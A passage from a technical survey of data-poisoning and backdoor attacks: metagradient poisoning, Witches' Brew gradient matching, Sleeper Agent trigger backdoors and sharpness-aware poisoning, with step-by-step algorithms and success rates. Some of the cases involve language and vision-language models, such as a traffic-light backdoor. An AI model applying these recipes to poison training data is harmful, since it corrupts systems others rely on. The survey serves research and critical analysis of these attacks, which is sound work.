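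The tree has log_k T levels, and the algorithm holds at most about k states at each level, so it stores on the order of k log_k T states instead of T. Each level also requires another pass over the training run, which brings the total computation to 1 + log_k T training runs. For 10,000 steps and k = 10, the algorithm stores about 40 states and does the computation of five training runs. With k = 100, it stores about 200 states and does the computation of three.

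The resulting derivatives are very accurate for a training run that the attacker can repeat. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) used them to predict how a small image classifier's losses would change if random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10 were left out of its training data. The predictions correlated at 0.96 with the results of retraining, while those of earlier methods reached only 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97.

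In both experiments the retrained model kept the original starting parameters and data order. With a fresh seed, the expected squared error of a prediction f̂ splits into two parts:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

Here f is the result of a random training run on the changed data. A better method can shrink the first term. The second term is the variation between runs, which no calculation from the data can remove. Ilyas and Engstrom note that averaging over seeds turns a good method for one run into a good method for the average run. An attacker with exact metagradients therefore still needs many runs, much as MetaPoison needed many surrogates.

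### Metasmoothness

Even an exact derivative can be useless to an attacker. It describes the effect of an infinitely small change to the data, but the attacker must make finite changes. If a slight change makes training follow a very different path, the gradient at one dataset gives little information about nearby datasets.

Engstrom and colleagues define a measure of this problem, which they call metasmoothness. Let f(z) be the result of training on data z, v a direction in which to change the data, and h a small step size. The slope over one step is

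Δ(z) = [f(z + hv) − f(z)] / h

and the measure is how much the slope changes over the next step:

|Δ(z + hv) − Δ(z)| / h

A small value means that training responds smoothly. The calculation takes three training runs, at z, z + hv and z + 2hv. If the attacker's loss goes from 1.0 to 0.9 to 0.8, the slope is constant and the measure is zero. If it goes from 1.0 to 0.9 to 1.3, the first step lowers the loss but the second raises it sharply, so the measure is larger. In practice, Engstrom and colleagues look at the trained parameters instead of a single output. They check how consistently the parameters move in the same direction over the two steps, and give more weight to those that move furthest.

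Many standard training procedures do poorly on this measure, but small changes to the network can help. For their poisoning attack, Engstrom and colleagues replaced max pooling with average pooling, moved batch normalisation before the activation functions (the nonlinear part of each layer), and divided the last layer's output by ten. Max pooling passes on only the largest of several neighbouring values, so a tiny change to a pixel can switch which value gets through. Average pooling avoids this switching by using all the values.

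### The metagradient attack

Engstrom and colleagues then used metagradients for an availability attack on CIFAR-10. The attacker could set the pixels of 1,000 of the 40,000 training images (2.5%) to any valid values. This limit on pixel changes is much looser than MetaPoison's, so the poisoned images need not look ordinary.

At each step, the attacker trained a newly initialised surrogate on reshuffled data, computed the metagradient with REPLAY and updated all the poisoned images. The attack therefore averages over seeds too, but across successive updates instead of within each one. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also initialise and retrain their model at every step of their regression attack, although this is hardly necessary for a problem with a single optimum.

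Test accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, whereas Gradient Cancelling, the best previous method, lowered it by less than one point under the same limit on pixel values. The 14-point drop cannot come from fitting the poisons to one seed, because the surrogates kept changing.

However, these victims used the metasmooth network, and a real victim has no reason to use average pooling. Engstrom and colleagues therefore put the same poisons into the training set of a standard version of the network, and its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. About three-quarters of the damage carried over, so an attacker can make poisons on a smoothed copy of a network and use them against the ordinary one.

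This is still a narrow test of transfer. The two networks are similar, differing in details such as pooling and the placement of normalisation, and both train on the same data. The result does not show how well the poisons would work against an unrelated architecture, a different optimiser or a much longer training schedule. Training in these experiments lasted fewer than 20 epochs, a tenth as long as for MetaPoison's victims. The attack was also an availability attack, so it does not show that metagradients would beat MetaPoison at a targeted one, where the seed matters more.

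### Later uses of metagradients

The best evidence of wider transfer comes from privacy research. To check whether a training method leaks information about its data, auditors insert special examples, called canaries, and then try to tell from the trained model which ones it was trained on. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2026) optimised canaries on a small model with ordinary SGD. The canaries remained effective on larger models trained with DP-SGD, a private method that limits each example's gradient and adds noise. The model and training procedure changed more here than in the tests by Engstrom and colleagues. But a poison, unlike a canary, has to change the model's output on other inputs, not just leave a detectable trace of itself.

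Text needs a different approach, because an attacker cannot change a word by a small fraction, as they can a pixel. Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, instead differentiate the chosen objective with respect to the weight of each training example. The derivative measures how much an example helps the objective, and they use it as a reward to train a language model that writes the examples. In one demonstration, this model paraphrased Wikipedia articles so that 96 steps of training on the text produced a scannable QR code in the signs of the weight changes of GPT-2, an older language model. They warn that the same control could make subtle poisoning possible.

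These experiments also show when longer unrolling helps. Using a smaller image as the target, Thrush and colleagues compared metagradients through 1, 8 and 96 training steps, and always tested the text by training GPT-2 for 96 steps. Only the generator trained with 96-step metagradients produced a perfect image. The optimiser mattered even more, as metagradients taken through SGD failed, whereas those taken through Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, worked. These results are consistent with MetaPoison's finding that two steps are enough, because here the victim started from the same pre-trained GPT-2 as the surrogate, which makes fitting one run closely an advantage.

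Thrush and colleagues tested transfer to a different starting model once. They used metagradients to reward a generator for text that improved one version of Llama 3.2 in another language, and the generator learned to write in that language. Its text also improved the base version of Llama 3.2, in a training run much longer than the single step they had simulated. This is weak evidence that poisons transfer, because German text would improve almost any model's German. A hidden effect such as the QR code would be a harder test.

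Longer training can also weaken a poison's effect. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that Infusion, an attack that uses influence functions to perturb training examples, changed behaviour reliably only in image models, and that its effects on transformers and language models shrank as training went on.

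## Gradient matching: making ordinary training steps serve the attacker

In gradient matching, the attacker uses one already trained surrogate model and adjusts the poisons until their training gradient points the same way as the gradient of the attacker's objective. This avoids simulating a training run. When the victim trains on the poisons, the ordinary steps that fit them also move the model towards the attacker's goal. Geiping and colleagues built the *Witches' Brew* attack on this idea in 2020, and most later attacks on networks trained from scratch either use it or are compared with it.

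### Copying the gradient of a mislabelled image

Suppose the attacker wants a model to classify a particular photograph of an otter as a Labrador. If the training set contained the otter with the label "Labrador", every gradient step on that example would lower the attacker's loss. The clean-label condition rules this out, but the attacker can alter real photographs of Labradors so that their combined gradient moves the parameters in nearly the same direction.

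Write a for the gradient of the attacker's objective, ∇θQ, and g for the average training gradient of the poisons, both at the surrogate's parameters θ. Ideally the two would be equal at every θ that the victim passes through. Geiping and colleagues consider this infeasible, because gradients change greatly in size over the course of training. They match only the direction, by minimising

1 − (a · g) / (‖a‖ ‖g‖)

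The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The loss is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite.

Suppose a network has two parameters, the attacker's gradient is a = (3, 4), and the poisons' training gradient is g = (4, 3). Both gradients have length 5 and their inner product is 12 + 12 = 24, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96 and the matching loss is 0.04. A training step of size 0.1 on the poisons moves the parameters by −0.1 × (4, 3) = (−0.4, −0.3). To first order, this changes the attacker's loss by 3 × (−0.4) + 4 × (−0.3) = −2.4. A step of the same size down the attacker's own gradient would have lowered it by 2.5, so training on the correctly labelled poisons achieves 96% of that reduction.

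To improve the poisons, the attacker differentiates the matching loss with respect to the poisons' pixels. This requires the same mixed derivative, ∂²L/∂θ∂z, as the implicit hypergradient, but no inverse Hessian and no chain of training steps. Except for the division by the gradients' lengths, it is equivalent to unrolling one very small training step. *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) derives its version of the method this way.

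Huang and colleagues found that one unrolled step was too few for MetaPoison, so something else must help gradient matching. It seems to work partly because it ignores the gradients' lengths. When Geiping and colleagues instead minimised the squared distance between a and g, success on ResNet-18 fell from 91% to 61%. The squared distance worked better only on very narrow networks.

### The algorithm

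The full attack works as follows:

1. Take a surrogate trained on clean data and keep its parameters fixed. Compute a, using the target image and the attacker's label.
2. Choose the images to poison from the class that the attacker wants the model to output. Give each a random perturbation within the budget.
3. Randomly shift, crop and sometimes mirror the poisons, as the victim's data augmentation would, and compute g and the matching loss.
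4. Backpropagate to the pixels, through the augmentation as well. Update the perturbations with a signed version of Adam, which uses only the sign of each update, so that every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount.
5. Project the result back into the budget, by cutting any change that exceeds the limit down to the limit.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for 250 iterations. Then start again from new random perturbations, eight times in all, and keep the set of poisons with the lowest matching loss.

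Without step 3, the attack succeeded every time against victims that used no augmentation, but only 32.5% of the time against victims that did. Adding step 3 raised the success rate against augmenting victims to 91%. Geiping and colleagues found that this worked about as well as using an ensemble of eight surrogates and took much less computation. Cutting the optimisation from 250 iterations to 50 reduced the success rate to 40%.

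The calculation uses only the poisons, the target and the surrogate, so the attacker doesn't need the rest of the training set. For ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the attacker can download a trained classifier. Making the poisons then took less than four GPU hours, whereas MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 GPU days by the paper's estimate.

### From one aligned step to a whole training run

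Geiping and colleagues support the method with a two-part proposition about a victim that trains by gradient descent. Write ḡ for the gradient of the whole training loss, clean examples included, and C for the fastest rate at which a can change as the parameters move. A step of size α changes the attacker's loss by at most

−α (a · ḡ) + ½ C α² ‖ḡ‖²

The first term is the gain from alignment, and the second is the most that curvature can take away. The attacker's loss is therefore certain to fall if α is less than 2(a · ḡ) / (C‖ḡ‖²). The paper uses a stricter limit, in which the ratio of the two gradient lengths is inverted in the main text but correct in the appendix proof. If the poisons were the whole training set in the example above, the curvature term would be at most 0.125C, so the step would lower the attacker's loss for any C below 19.2.

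According to the second part of the proposition, if the cosine eventually stays above a fixed positive value, the attacker's gradient shrinks to zero, so training converges to a stationary point of the attacker's loss. But this doesn't follow from the stated conditions, because the proof only works if the steps are close to the maximum size, and the proposition doesn't set a minimum.

A model with one parameter gives a counterexample. Let the training loss be ½θ² and the attacker's loss ½(θ + 1)². Starting from θ = 1 with a step size of 0.5, θ halves at every step. Both gradients stay positive, so their cosine similarity is always 1. Yet the attacker's loss falls from 2 towards 0.5 and no lower, because θ converges to 0, the minimum of the training loss, where the attacker's gradient is still 1.

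Gradient alignment therefore makes each training step useful to the attacker, but there may not be enough of these steps for the attack to succeed. The poisons have to move the target across the decision boundary before the network fits its training data and the gradients shrink. Even if training reaches a stationary point of the attacker's loss, the model may not give the target the attacker's label there.

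Another gap between the proposition and the attack is that the proposition concerns the gradient of all the data, whereas the algorithm aligns only the poisons' gradient with a. If 1% of the examples are poisons with the gradient (4, 3), they contribute 0.01 × 24 = 0.24 to the inner product with a. The other 99% cancel this if their average gradient has an inner product of only −0.25 with a. Clean training does push against the attack, because fitting real otters makes the model more likely to recognise the target as an otter.

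The other gap is that the algorithm enforces alignment at one parameter vector, and the victim passes through thousands of others, starting from a random point that the attacker has never seen. Jian and Yang work out how far alignment at the start of training can carry. In the notation used here, their bound after T steps is

Q(θ_T) ≤ Q(θ_0) − αT(A_0 − ε_T), where ε_T = (α/2)[bG(T − 1) + CG²]

A_0 is the inner product of the attacker's gradient and the full training gradient at the starting parameters, G is the largest norm of the training gradient, and b bounds how fast the inner product can change as the parameters move. The penalty ε_T grows with the number of steps because the parameters may drift further from the point where the attacker measured the alignment.

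With A_0 = 1, α = 0.01, bG = 2 and CG² = 2, the penalty is 0.01T. The guaranteed drop in the attacker's loss is 0.01T(1 − 0.01T), which peaks at 0.25 after 50 steps and returns to zero after 100. The CIFAR-10 victim models in *Witches' Brew* trained for 40 epochs, or about 15,600 steps. A worst-case bound like this one therefore can't explain why the attack works on them, though it doesn't imply that the attack should fail.

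Geiping and colleagues offer one reason why alignment might carry over. With an unlimited budget, each poison could become the target image, and its gradient would then match the attacker's at every θ. A small budget allows only a partial version of this. They also measured the alignment while training one poisoned and one clean ResNet-18. The cosine was positive for both in the first phase of training. After that it stayed positive only for the poisoned network, while ordinary training on clean data worked against the attacker. This is the best evidence for their account because they measured the full training gradient in a new run, not the quantity the attacker optimised.

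Jian and Yang test their own attack in an easier setting, because victims start from a published model that the attacker also has and train for only about 400 steps. The attack poisons vision-language models, which answer questions about images, while they learn to prefer the better of two answers. The first-order prediction closely matched the effect of one real training step. With 2% poisons and a perturbation budget of 8/255, a model with two billion parameters described red traffic lights as green in 98% of test images. The rate fell to 41–59% when Jian and Yang trained three other models on the same perturbed images. On their two other tasks, it fell from 80% and 67% to between 12% and 21%.

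### Results in 2020

For the main CIFAR-10 tests, Geiping and colleagues drew ten random combinations of target image, poison class and images to poison. For each combination, they made one set of poisons and trained eight newly initialised victims on it. The attacker knew the victims' architecture. These victims were more realistic than MetaPoison's, with data augmentation, weight decay and a clean accuracy of about 92%. At a poison rate of 1% and a budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded 90% of the time on ResNet-18, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison. The poisons lowered the victims' accuracy on other images by only about 0.1 percentage points.

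The feature collision and bullseye polytope objectives, run in the same algorithm with the same augmentation and restarts, succeeded 1% and 4% of the time on ResNet-18. Since everything else was equal, gradient matching's higher success rate must come from its loss, which involves the parameters of every layer and not only the features at the end of the network.

A harder test used the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, with 100 fixed scenarios and half the perturbation budget, 8/255. No earlier attack had exceeded 4% on any of its three architectures when victims trained from scratch. The success rates for gradient matching depended on which surrogates the attacker used:

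| Surrogates | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNet-V2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% |

Adding more surrogates of the same architecture improved the attack on that architecture but not on VGG11, which lacks the shortcut connections between layers that the other two have. Adding VGG11 surrogates raised success against VGG11 from 7–8% to 35%. So random restarts and augmentation deal with much of the uncertainty about the seed, but to attack an unfamiliar architecture, the attacker still needs a surrogate similar to it.

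The ImageNet results rest on fewer runs, with ten targets and one victim for each. With 0.05% of the images poisoned and a budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded against eight of ten ResNet-18 victims trained from scratch. Geiping and colleagues also tested victims that collect only part of the data. When they removed a random half of the training set, poisons included, all five attacks succeeded, and when they removed 70%, three of five did. The attack can therefore survive the loss of many poisons, but there were too few runs to estimate how often it does.

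Finally, they uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google Cloud AutoML, the commercial service that Huang and colleagues had attacked with CIFAR-10. They ran the attack five times on one target, with a poison rate of 0.1% and a much larger perturbation budget of 32/255. The attacker's label was among the service's top five predictions in all five runs, but was its first choice in only one. The rest of the paper counts only first choices as successes.

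The 90% success rate fell to 73% when He and colleagues later reran the attack on CIFAR-10 with the same poison rate and budget but trained the victims for 160 epochs instead of 40. They attribute the difference to the longer training, which fits the concern that alignment weakens as the parameters move away from the surrogate's. With smaller budgets of 8/255 and 4/255, the success rates were 35% and 10%. Switching the victim's optimiser from SGD to Adam did not weaken the attack (80%), but changing the architecture did. At 16/255, poisons made on ResNet-18 succeeded 69% of the time on MobileNet-V2, 43% on VGG11 and 36% on a pre-trained vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

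### Sleeper Agent: from one image to a trigger

*Witches' Brew* works best for a single target. With the poison rate fixed at 1%, the success rate for each target fell from 90% with one target to 65% with two and 36% with four. Raising the poison rate to 4% for the four targets brought the success rate back only to 65%. Unrelated images have different gradients, and one set of poisons cannot match them all.

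A backdoor attack has many targets that share a trigger. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) used gradient matching to make a network misclassify any image from one class, the source class, when it carries a small coloured patch. The attacker's gradient a becomes an average over training images from the source class, each with the patch added and the attacker's label. The poisons are slightly altered images from the class that the attacker wants the model to output. None of them contains the patch, which the attacker reveals only when using the backdoor, so a person who inspects the training data will not find it.

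When the attacker matched gradients at a fixed surrogate, as in *Witches' Brew*, the trained model assigned only 34% of patched images to the attacker's class. Souri and colleagues added two things to this method.

The first is the choice of which images to perturb. The attacker picks the candidates with the largest training gradients, computed at the surrogate's parameters. This compensates for the cosine, which ignores gradient length. At a given angle, a poison with a longer gradient has a larger inner product with a, and so has more influence relative to the clean data.

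The second is retraining the surrogate while making the poisons. A surrogate trained on clean data has not been trained on the poisons, and the perturbations can overfit to it. Souri and colleagues therefore split the 250 optimisation steps into five rounds of 50. After each of the first four rounds, they retrain the surrogate on the poisoned dataset and continue from its new parameters. The attacker doesn't differentiate through the retraining, so this is much simpler than computing a hypergradient. The attacker can correct the poisons after the network has adapted to an earlier version of them, but cannot predict how it will adapt to the next change. Each retraining takes 40 epochs, which gives up part of the computation that gradient matching saves.

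The two additions contributed about equally. These are the results for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, with 1% poisons and a budget of 16/255:

| Version of the attack | Patched images misclassified as intended |
|---|---|
| Gradient matching only | 34% |
| With retraining | 59% |
| With image selection | 63% |
| With both | 85% |

Retraining added 25 percentage points to the basic attack and 22 to the version with selection. Selection added 30 points to the basic attack and 26 to the version with retraining. The two effects are nearly additive, which suggests that retraining and selection solve different problems. All four versions also put the patch in random positions while making the poisons. With a fixed position, the basic attack reached only 19%. The attack reached 71% with two retrainings, 85% with four, and 86% with eight, which took twice the computation of four.

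Souri and colleagues tested the effect of selection and retraining by tracking gradient alignment throughout the victims' training. Poisons made with both stayed much better aligned with the attacker's gradient than those made by the basic attack. The benefits of retraining and of averaging over surrogates partly overlap. Using four ResNet-18 surrogates instead of one raised success from 63% to 75% without retraining, but only from 85% to 88% with it, a gain smaller than the standard error.

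On ImageNet, with 0.05% of the images poisoned, retraining the surrogate twice doubled Sleeper Agent's success rate from 22% to 44%. A smaller perturbation budget weakens Sleeper Agent even more than the targeted attack. On CIFAR-10, halving the budget to 8/255 cut its success rate from 85% to 37%. He et al. found a similar drop, from 91% to 32%, in victims trained for 160 epochs. Given the 91% success rate, longer training does not seem to weaken Sleeper Agent as it does *Witches' Brew*. Retraining the surrogate on the poisons may be the reason, though no test has isolated its effect.

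Retraining did not make poisons transfer reliably to unknown architectures. Poisons made on a single ResNet-18, with four retrainings, succeeded 29% of the time on MobileNet-V2 and 32% on VGG11. Poisons made without retraining on an ensemble of surrogates, none of which shared the victim's architecture, succeeded 42% and 55% of the time. When the ensemble included the victim's architecture, the rates rose to 67% and 85%. An attacker who retrains a single surrogate learns how one kind of network responds to the poisons, but another kind may respond differently.

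The surrogate's training also has to resemble the victim's. *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (2023) applies gradient matching to victims that use adversarial training, in which each step fits images altered to raise the model's loss. The attacker therefore uses an adversarially trained surrogate and matches the gradients of the poisons after this alteration, because the victim will fit those versions.

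Some newer backdoor attacks do not use surrogates. *Checkerboard* (2026) calculates a trigger pattern from a formula based on the statistics of natural images, without repeated optimisation. Such a trigger cannot overfit to a surrogate's parameters, but the attacker places the pattern itself in the training images, which Sleeper Agent was designed to avoid.

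## Optimising for the worst nearby model: sharpness-aware poisoning

An attacker with a single surrogate can prepare for retraining by making poisons that still work when the surrogate's parameters shift slightly in the direction that hurts the attack most. This idea comes from a training method that looks for flat regions of the loss, and He et al. (ICLR 2024) used it to build the Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack (SAPA). SAPA takes little more computation than gradient matching and succeeds more often on new training runs. It is less clear why it works, because a retrained victim model normally ends up far outside the small region that the attack covers.

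### Sharpness and sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness is the most that a loss can rise when the parameters move a short distance. For a training loss L, parameters θ and a radius ρ, it is

max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + v) − L(θ)

where v is a shift in the parameters. With one parameter and ρ = 0.1, the loss 50θ² has a sharpness of 0.5 at θ = 0, and the loss θ² has a sharpness of 0.01. Both losses are zero at that point, but the first rises much more steeply on either side.

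Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a way of training ordinary models to do better on new data. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, start from the fact that, among the many parameter settings with much the same training loss, some do better on new data than others. They prove that, under some technical conditions and with high probability over the choice of training set,

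loss on new data ≤ max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + v) + h(‖θ‖² / ρ²)

where h is an increasing function. A larger ρ makes the second term smaller but the first term larger. The exact form of h depends on details of the proof, so Foret and colleagues replace that term with an ordinary penalty on large weights. SAM then minimises the first term, which is the training loss plus its sharpness.

Finding the true maximum over millions of parameters would take too long, so SAM approximates the loss near θ by a straight slope. If g is the gradient at θ, the loss at θ + v is roughly L(θ) + v · g. When ‖v‖ is ordinary Euclidean length, the shift that raises this most is

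v = ρg / ‖g‖

If the gradient is g = (3, 4) and ρ = 0.05, then g has length 5 and v = (0.03, 0.04). The loss should rise by about 0.05 × 5 = 0.25.

Foret and colleagues also give a formula for other ways of measuring length. For the p-norm, with q chosen so that 1/p + 1/q = 1, it is

v = ρ · sign(g) |g|^(q−1) / (‖g‖_q^q)^(1/p)

where the sign, absolute value and power apply to each entry of g separately. Setting p = 2 gives back the Euclidean formula. With p = ∞, which limits the largest change to any one parameter, every parameter moves by the full ρ, so the same gradient gives v = (0.05, 0.05).

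Each SAM training step has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient g on a batch of training examples.
2. Compute v from g.
3. Compute the gradient again at θ + v, on the same batch.
4. Go back to θ and take an ordinary training step with the second gradient.

v depends on θ, so an exact derivative would include terms with the Hessian. Foret and colleagues drop these terms to save time. In an initial experiment, including them made the results worse. They found this surprising and left it for later work.

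SAM needs two backpropagations per step, so Foret and colleagues let ordinary training run for twice as many epochs in their comparisons. SAM still did better, cutting the test error of a wide residual network from 2.2% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10, and from 16.1% to 12.8% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Foret and colleagues recommend ρ = 0.05 as a default.

### Making the attacker's loss flat

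A poisoner can apply the same idea to the attacker's loss, Q. He and colleagues begin with all the models that a victim might end up with, which they take to be those whose training loss on the poisoned data is below some threshold τ. The attacker would like to do well against the worst of them:

min over D_p of max over θ of Q(θ; D_T), subject to L(θ; D_tr + D_p) ≤ τ

If τ is the lowest loss that training can reach, this is the pessimistic bilevel problem. It has the same drawbacks, so SAPA replaces the set with a small ball around one trained model:

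min over D_p of max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of Q(θ* + v; D_T), subject to θ* = argmin over θ of L(θ; D_tr + D_p)

The problem now has three levels: training produces θ*, v is the shift that weakens the attack most, and the attacker chooses the poisons to work as well as possible under that shift.

SAM searches for parameters where the *training* loss is flat, whereas SAPA searches for poisons that lead to parameters where the *attacker's* loss is flat. The training loss at those parameters may be flat or sharp, so its sharpness may not reveal that a model is poisoned. In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on SAPA's poisons as one test of sharpness measurements.

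The poisons affect Q only through the trained parameters. They can steer training towards parameters where Q is low and stays low nearby, but they cannot change the shape of Q.

Suppose an attacker has to choose between two sets of poisons, A and B, which lead training to different places. Let θ be the distance from the end point of training along a single direction, and suppose that near the two end points the attacker's loss is

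Q_A = 50θ² and Q_B = 0.1 + θ²

At θ = 0, where the simulated training run ends, A looks better because its loss is 0, while B's is 0.1. But if the victim's parameters may differ from this by up to 0.1 in either direction, A's loss could be as high as 0.5, and B's could be at most 0.11. An attacker who plans for the worst nearby model therefore chooses B.

The two worst cases are equal at a radius ρ of about 0.045, so an attacker optimising for the worst case would choose A below that radius and B above it. An attacker who averaged over models spread evenly across the interval would not switch to B until ρ reached about 0.078, so the two attackers would choose different poisons between these values.

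### The algorithm

SAPA can be added to existing attacks. For targeted attacks, He and colleagues add it to gradient matching, where it changes only the gradient that the poisons have to match:

1. Train a surrogate on clean data and keep its parameters θ fixed.
2. Compute the gradient g of the attacker's loss at θ, and the shift v = ρg/‖g‖ with ρ = 0.05.
3. Compute the gradient of the attacker's loss again at θ + v.
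4. Adjust the poisons, within the perturbation budget, until their training gradient at θ points the same way as the gradient from step 3.

The new gradient is approximately

g + ρHg / ‖g‖

where H is here the Hessian of the attacker's loss. The extra term is the gradient of ρ‖g‖, so SAPA in effect adds a penalty on the steepness of the attacker's loss. Suppose again that g = (3, 4), and that Q has a curvature of 100 in the first parameter and none in the second. Moving by v = (0.03, 0.04) changes the gradient to (3 + 100 × 0.03, 4) = (6, 4). The poisons now have to push harder on the first parameter, where a small error would do the attack most harm. Poisons perfectly aligned with the original gradient would have a cosine of 0.94 with the new one.

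The formal problem is defined using the worst model near θ*, the model produced by training on the finished poisons. The algorithm simplifies this by computing the worst direction once, at a model trained on clean data, and keeping it fixed while the poisons change. SAPA therefore makes the attack robust around the clean model, and relies on the gradient there still being useful during the victim's training.

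This shortcut also means SAPA needs little extra compute, because computing the shift once adds only one gradient of the attacker's loss to the whole run of gradient matching. An attacker who uses four surrogates has to train all four and compute gradients on each of them at every iteration. Recomputing v at every iteration would take more compute, but SAPA would still need only one surrogate.

### Success on retrained victims

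He and colleagues made poisons with a ResNet-18 and trained the victims from random starting parameters for 160 epochs, repeating each experiment 50 times. The table gives their results for targeted attacks with a poison rate of 1% and a perturbation budget of 8/255:

| Dataset | Gradient matching | Gradient matching with SAPA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35.4% | 48.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.1% | 86.8% |

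The gains are 13 and about 25 percentage points. If each repeat were a single success or failure, the standard errors of these differences would be about 10 and 8 points. The true errors are probably smaller, because 35.4% of 50 is not a whole number, so each repeat must have covered several outcomes. The gain on CIFAR-100 is still the more certain of the two.

The higher success rates on CIFAR-100, with or without SAPA, may come from its smaller classes. It has 50,000 training images, 500 per class, so a poison rate of 1% is enough to alter every image in the class that the attacker wants the model to output. On CIFAR-10, the same 500 poisons make up only a tenth of a class.

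For backdoor attacks, He and colleagues compare SAPA with Sleeper Agent. They also vary the victim's optimiser and architecture, and test victims trained with SAM and with Mix-Up, which blends pairs of images and their labels. They report that SAPA strengthens several types of attack against several kinds of retraining uncertainty. The SAM test is useful because the attacker's surrogate did not simulate SAM training, which steers the victim towards flat training loss and so to different parameters from those SGD would reach.

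### Two figures for the same backdoor attack

In their results for other architectures, He and colleagues give two success rates for their baseline, Sleeper Agent, when the victim is a VGG11, 85.8% and 31.9%. They say they made all the poisons on ResNet-18, and they don't explain the difference in their appendix.

The original Sleeper Agent experiments may explain the difference. The lower figure is almost exactly the success rate that Souri and colleagues found on VGG11 with poisons made on a single ResNet-18. When they made the poisons on VGG11 itself, the success rate was 75% in one experiment and 87% in another. The higher figure therefore seems to come from an attack whose surrogate had the same architecture as the victim, and the lower one from an attack that had to transfer between architectures.

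The 54-point gap between He and colleagues' figures is unlikely to be due to chance. Sleeper Agent's success varies a great deal with the choice of classes, which is probably why Souri and colleagues' own two figures for VGG11 differ, but they differ by only 11 points.

If this reading is right, only the comparison with the lower baseline tests whether SAPA helps against an unfamiliar architecture. The higher baseline would be the baseline for a test in which only the random seed and other training details were new. Souri and colleagues also found that poisons made on VGG11 succeeded 57% of the time on ResNet-18, nearly twice the rate in the other direction, so results from one pair of architectures can't be generalised to transfer as a whole.

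### A small ball and distant solutions

SAPA's formal argument depends on the worst model in the ball being a good substitute for the worst model a victim might train. The two-parameter loss from earlier sections, (θ1 + θ2 − 1)² with Q = 1 − θ2, shows how far apart these two models can be. Suppose the attacker's surrogate trains from (0, 0) and stops at (0.5, 0.5), where Q = 0.5. The gradient of Q is (0, −1), so with ρ = 0.05 the worst nearby model is (0.5, 0.45), where Q = 0.55. A victim that starts from (1, 0) stays there, with Q = 1, and is about 0.71 away from the surrogate, or 14 times the radius of the ball.

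The point (0.5, 0.45) also does not solve the training problem. Its training loss is 0.0025, so a victim that passed through it would keep training until it reached the line. The ball therefore leaves out models that victims reach and includes models where no victim would stop.

In a real network the ball is even smaller by comparison. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so a shift of length 0.05 spread evenly over them changes each one by about 0.000015. A single SGD step covers the same distance if the learning rate is 0.1 and the gradient has length 0.5. A victim that trains on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs at a typical batch size of 128 takes more than 60,000 steps, so two runs with different seeds will not end within 0.05 of each other.

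The ball around a ResNet-18 does not contain a VGG11, or any other architecture, at any radius, because the shift v changes only the values of the ResNet-18's own parameters.

Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) nevertheless use the method for this purpose in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*. They attack recommender systems, which predict what each user will like from the behaviour of all users. The attacker registers fake users, whose invented histories are the poisons, to make the system recommend certain items more often. To show why transfer is a problem, Xie and colleagues first used an existing attack to promote five items in MovieLens-1M, a dataset of film ratings. The items then appeared in users' top ten 32% more often on the surrogate, but only 16–22% more often on three other recommenders.

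SharpAP, by Xie and colleagues, has the same three levels as SAPA but follows the formal problem more closely. In every round, the attacker trains the surrogate on the real and fake users together, finds the worst shift around the trained model, and then updates the fake users. The shift therefore reflects the current fake users, but the attacker has to retrain the surrogate each round. They report that SharpAP improves transfer to other recommenders on three datasets.

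Their theoretical argument for this has a gap. They correctly note that the average attack loss over all plausible victims cannot exceed the loss on the worst one, so lowering the worst-case loss lowers an upper bound on the average. But they then replace the worst plausible victim with the worst model in a small ball around the surrogate, which they presume is also a plausible victim. The loss on that model is an upper bound only for models inside the ball. In the two-parameter example, that loss is 0.55, but a victim outside the ball has a loss of 1.

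The recommenders in this test may also be more alike than image classifiers are. Such models typically represent each user and item as a list of numbers and score a match by multiplying the two lists together. A shift in those numbers can resemble a change from one recommender to another, whereas a shift in ResNet-18's weights does not resemble a change to a vision transformer.

### Why it might work anyway

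If victim models trained from new seeds lie outside the ball, SAPA's results on them need another explanation. It may be that when the attacker's loss is flat, the model usually also misclassifies with high confidence.

For a choice between two classes, let m be the margin by which the attacker's class outscores the true one. With the usual classification loss, the attacker's loss is Q = log(1 + e^(−m)), and its slope with respect to m has size 1/(1 + e^m). On the decision boundary, where m = 0, the loss is 0.69 and the slope is 0.5. At m = 3, both are about 0.05. The attacker's loss therefore flattens as the target moves deeper into the attacker's class, so poisons optimised for flatness will tend to push the target in that direction.

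A larger margin helps against changes of any kind, including a new seed that produces a victim far from the surrogate. In Huang and colleagues' test with 72 victims, the outputs for the target clustered around the decision boundary. In such cases, a modest increase in the margin would turn many failures into successes, even if no victim were close to the worst model that SAPA optimised for.

Another possibility is that different training runs share some of their steep directions. If a feature of the target image strongly affects its classification in every trained network, a gradient that gives more weight to this feature will be useful at other solutions too. This would fit the improvement across seeds, and the improvement should then be smaller on architectures that rely on different features.

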